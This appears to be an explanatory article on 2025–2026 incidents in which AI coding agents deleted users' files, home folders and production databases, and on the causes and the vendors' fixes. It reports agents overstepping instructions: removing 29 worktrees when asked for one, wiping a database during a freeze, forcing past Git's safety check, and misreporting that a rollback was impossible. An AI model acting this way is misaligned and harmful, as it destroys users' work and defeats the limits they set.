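About a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, developers began to report on X that its largest version, Sol, had deleted their data. Matt Shumer, an investor who runs OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of his Mac's files. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol was doing a cleanup task at the time. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his entire production database, the one that holds a service's live data. It-daily's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files* quotes a post in which he said no other model had ever done this to him. EWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes the experience of a third developer, Joey Kudish, who said Sol finished his task correctly, then started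 a cleanup and deleted files it had no reason to touch.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, posted an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions and found that they happened most often in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto-review, a feature that has a second agent check risky actions. The model tried to set the variable `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

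### The `$HOME` mistake

`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that the shell and the programs it starts can read. On a Mac or Linux computer, it holds the path of the user's home folder, such as `/Users/anna`, which contains the user's documents, photos and usually coding projects. Many programs also keep settings and caches there, so an agent testing one has good reason to temporarily point `$HOME` to a throwaway folder and avoid changing the user's real settings.

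Sottiaux gives only the outline, but the commands might run like this:

1. The agent creates an empty folder, `/tmp/test-home`.
2. It sets `HOME=/tmp/test-home` and runs the test.
3. It cleans up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`.

If `$HOME` still has its new value at step 3, the shell replaces it with the temporary path and the command deletes a folder nobody needs. Otherwise, the shell substitutes `/Users/anna` and the command deletes Anna's home directory. Sottiaux doesn't explain why the new value is lost. This commonly happens when an agent starts a new shell for each command, because a variable set in one shell disappears when that shell closes.

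The last command looks the same in both cases, so a user who reads it in an approval prompt can't tell which folder it will delete. It would have been much safer for the agent to create its own variable, such as `TEST_DIR`. If that variable lost its value, the command would become `rm -rf ""`, which deletes nothing.

The default sandbox would have confined most of the damage to the project folder. But because that folder usually sits inside the home folder, a mistaken `rm -rf "$HOME"` could still have deleted the project's working files, including any uncommitted changes.

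### Reports that `$HOME` doesn't explain

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects OpenAI's explanation with the case of Shumer's Mac. The explanation fits that case well, since he lost nearly everything during a cleanup. It fits Lemos's case poorly, because a production database normally runs on a server, not in a developer's home folder.

Vaughan writes that Sol had decided, without being asked, to run "destructive integration tests" on Lemos's system. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, often with a real database, and many of them empty the database first so that every run starts from the same state. This is harmless on a test copy, but if the project's settings contain the address of the live database, the tests erase customers' data. This is the most likely explanation of what happened to Lemos, though he hasn't published enough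 to confirm it. Kudish's report has too little detail to assign it to either cause.

Vaughan also says that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, though Sottiaux's "most commonly" allows for exceptions. Some users in full-access mode may not have chosen it. OpenAI later closed off a way for Codex to enter the mode unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. This weakens the common argument that the victims were solely to blame.

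### What OpenAI changed

In July, Sottiaux announced a revised developer message (the standing instructions Codex gives the model), more guidance towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem and said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", according to the InfoWorld report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026).

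Renascence reports that by 20 August, Codex was checking the target of a deletion command before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened its automated checks on high-risk deletions, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes test results.

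The check on the target is probably the most valuable of these, because it works even if the model has misunderstood the situation. Just before a command runs, the harness can work out which folder `$HOME` refers to and refuse to delete a home folder. But an agent can write a Python script that deletes files when it runs, and a test can empty a database without containing a deletion command the harness looks for, so Lemos could lose his database again even with this check in place.

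Complaints have continued with newer models. In November 2026, a user named lasertiger reported on Codex's public issue tracker that GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a server it was asked only to restart (*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). Systemd is the program that starts and manages other services on most Linux machines. The user put the cost at more than $10,000. If this one customer's account is accurate, the damage went well beyond the home-folder mistake.

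### Earlier Codex cases

The best evidence about GPT-5-Codex comes from OpenAI's own *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an inquiry into users' complaints about the model. OpenAI found reports of the model deleting a file and recreating it after failing to apply a patch (a set of edits to existing text). The result is correct if both steps succeed, but the file is lost if the user interrupts the agent after the first step or the second step fails. For the user with an hour of uncommitted changes in `invoice.py`, that would be as bad as a `git restore`. OpenAI said it would train future models not to do this and would limit high-risk sequences of edits within a week.

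*ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. The account comes from a single Reddit user, but a Windows programmer can check the mechanism. The user wanted a script to delete `pycache` folders, where Python keeps temporary files, and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one that wiped the whole drive. The script ran in PowerShell, the modern Windows shell, but called `rmdir` through the older command line. It put a backslash before the quotation marks around the folder's path to mark them as part of the text, but PowerShell uses a backtick for that. The older command line read the stray backslash as a path, and a lone backslash in Windows means the top of the current drive. The script had also turned off the confirmation prompt.

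*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a report on OpenAI's forum, describes a similar accident. A Codex agent tried to remove a small test folder, but the path apparently got lost between the two shells, and the command deleted the contents of the workspace instead. The command timed out after about 14 seconds, far longer than deleting a small folder should take. The poster considers the lost path the most plausible explanation but says it isn't proven.

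The March 2026 reports about GPT-5.4 in the Codex app for Windows describe larger losses with less evidence. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), an Australian user says months of work vanished from his desktop and several project folders while he was working normally. He sent OpenAI a legal claim and asked it to preserve its server logs, because the deletion had also destroyed the logs on his machine. He blames a failure of the app's sandbox, but he lists the mode as full access, which turns the sandbox off.

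Another user in the same thread had told Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. It began deleting the whole C: drive, and he lost about 700 GB. A user who lost 240 GB explains in the thread that he had turned on full access because Codex couldn't create files inside the sandbox without running Python scripts. When a safeguard interferes with ordinary work, people have a reason to switch it off.

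The Australian user also lists older incidents. In one from September 2025, which he sources to a forum thread, GPT-5-Codex supposedly tried to run `sudo rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on the computer, without being told to. This report is third-hand and describes only an attempt, so it is weak evidence compared with OpenAI's own inquiry.

### Wrong paths in other companies' agents

Anthropic's Claude Code has caused accidents very similar to the `$HOME` case. In November 2025, it created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell treated `~` as the standard abbreviation for the user's home folder and passed that to `rm` instead. Quotation marks around the `~` would have prevented the loss. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes the incident, based on a report on Claude Code's issue tracker. Docker benefits from such stories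 because it sells software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer, but the shell does handle `~` this way.

In August 2026, Claude deleted the 700 GB home folder of a developer who was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, meaning that one name stood for two different things. Anthropic's software had automatically switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed.

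The following month, Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent was repairing software that analyses stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. The developer had told it to change only the test copy. But that environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent followed them into the live files and deleted those too, as SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains. It also damaged the Git repository so badly that its history couldn't be recovered. When the developer described the accident on Reddit, users criticised him for having no copy on another machine. He has since deleted the post, so his account is hard to verify.

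In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, to move his files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can give the file the missing folder's name instead. Each file then took the same name and overwrote the one before.

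Later that year, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment for agents, asked it to clear a project's cache. The agent ran the deletion on the root of his D: drive instead and erased the drive's contents. Google said it was investigating. The forum report *CRITICAL BUG* describes Antigravity wiping a C: drive, including decades of family photographs and financial records. Its poster complains that the agent could run the command without approval.

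### Instructions, edits and live databases

In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (2026), Alexandre Gaubert, a developer at the software company Mergify, describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale Git worktree. Thirty seconds later, it had removed all 29 of his active ones. Gaubert admits that he approved the agent's suggestion to clean up without examining it. The agent used `--force` to override Git's check for uncommitted changes, as Sol did on the wrong virtual machines at OpenAI. Removing a worktree normally leaves its commits in the main repository, but Gaubert lost his uncommitted changes.

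People outside programming now run the same risk. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov used it to organise his wife's desktop. Docker reports that he had allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. He got them back because Dropbox, a file-storage service, kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

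The cases most like those OpenAI trained its agents to avoid are also the least famous. Between 25 April and 8 May 2026, three users independently reported on Claude Code's issue tracker that Claude Code had destroyed their uncommitted work with Git commands. yurukusa collected the reports in *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* and noted that the users had different operating systems and versions of the program.

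Live databases raise a different problem, because the agent may be running a normal command where it should never have had access. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

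That separation protects only Replit's customers. In March 2026, Claude Code deleted a production setup, including its database and the snapshots meant to restore it, 2.5 years of records in all, according to *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026). Snapshots are of little use as a backup if the agent can delete them with the same access it uses for the database. In April, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a production database in nine seconds, according to a list of incidents on gentic.news.

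### Which losses the training could have prevented

The table groups the main cases by cause and gives a judgment on whether training the agent on a simulated user's conflicting edits would have addressed them, whichever company made the agent.

| Cause | Cases | Could training on conflicting edits have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding edits | Three Claude Code reports from April and May 2026 | Probably, in at least some of them |
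| Wrong path | `$HOME`, the `~` folder, the stray backslash, Windows junctions, Gemini CLI | No |
| Misread or exceeded instruction | 29 worktrees, family photos, law notes | Possibly for the worktrees |
| Excess permissions | Replit, Cursor and probably Lemos's database | No |

In most of the wrong-path cases, the agent was trying to delete a temporary folder or a cache, which was reasonable, but the command deleted something else. The agent wasn't choosing between its own work and the user's. An agent can be very careful with other people's edits and still make this kind of mistake, for example by leaving out a backtick that PowerShell needs.

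It is harder to say whose work the worktrees held, because Claude Code can create a worktree for each task and may have written some of the lost changes itself in earlier sessions. An agent trained to protect edits it didn't make might still discard those changes, although the user wanted to keep them. An agent that checked its command against Gaubert's request would have helped, because the request covered one worktree and the command removed 29.

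Excess permissions also made many of the other losses worse. Full-access mode allowed the `$HOME` mistake to spread from one project to the whole home folder, though it didn't cause the mistake. The table lists a case under permissions only if access to live data was the main problem.

Training on edits may teach a model something broader, such as checking who owns a file before deleting it, but Sol shows that the skill doesn't reliably carry over to `rm` commands with the wrong target. OpenAI relied on training to keep Sol from overwriting users' edits, and it scored 0.83 on the avoidance test, yet it still deleted home folders. The training may still have helped, since a model without it might have done worse.

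### Why the reports don't give a rate

The public can't calculate the rate of these accidents because it knows neither how many occurred nor how many sessions people ran. Suppose ten users lost their home folders in July 2026. The rate would be one in 10,000 sessions if people ran 100,000 Codex sessions in full-access mode that month, and one in ten million if they ran 100 million. Sottiaux's "extremely rarely" could fairly describe either rate, depending on whether the reader is thinking of a single session or a year of daily use.

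The same gap makes it unsafe to rank the companies. Most of the cases above involve Codex or Claude Code, but these agents may have more users, or users more inclined to file public reports. A fall in complaints after August wouldn't prove that OpenAI's fixes worked either, since newspapers lose interest in a bug once they have covered it.

The reports also don't show which causes are most common. Someone whose Mac is suddenly empty notices at once, and other people will share the story. A programmer whose agent reverted an hour of edits may not notice until an old bug comes back a week later, and may then assume she forgot to save the file. Reverted edits, the kind of loss OpenAI trained its models to avoid, are probably much more common than the little news coverage they get suggests.
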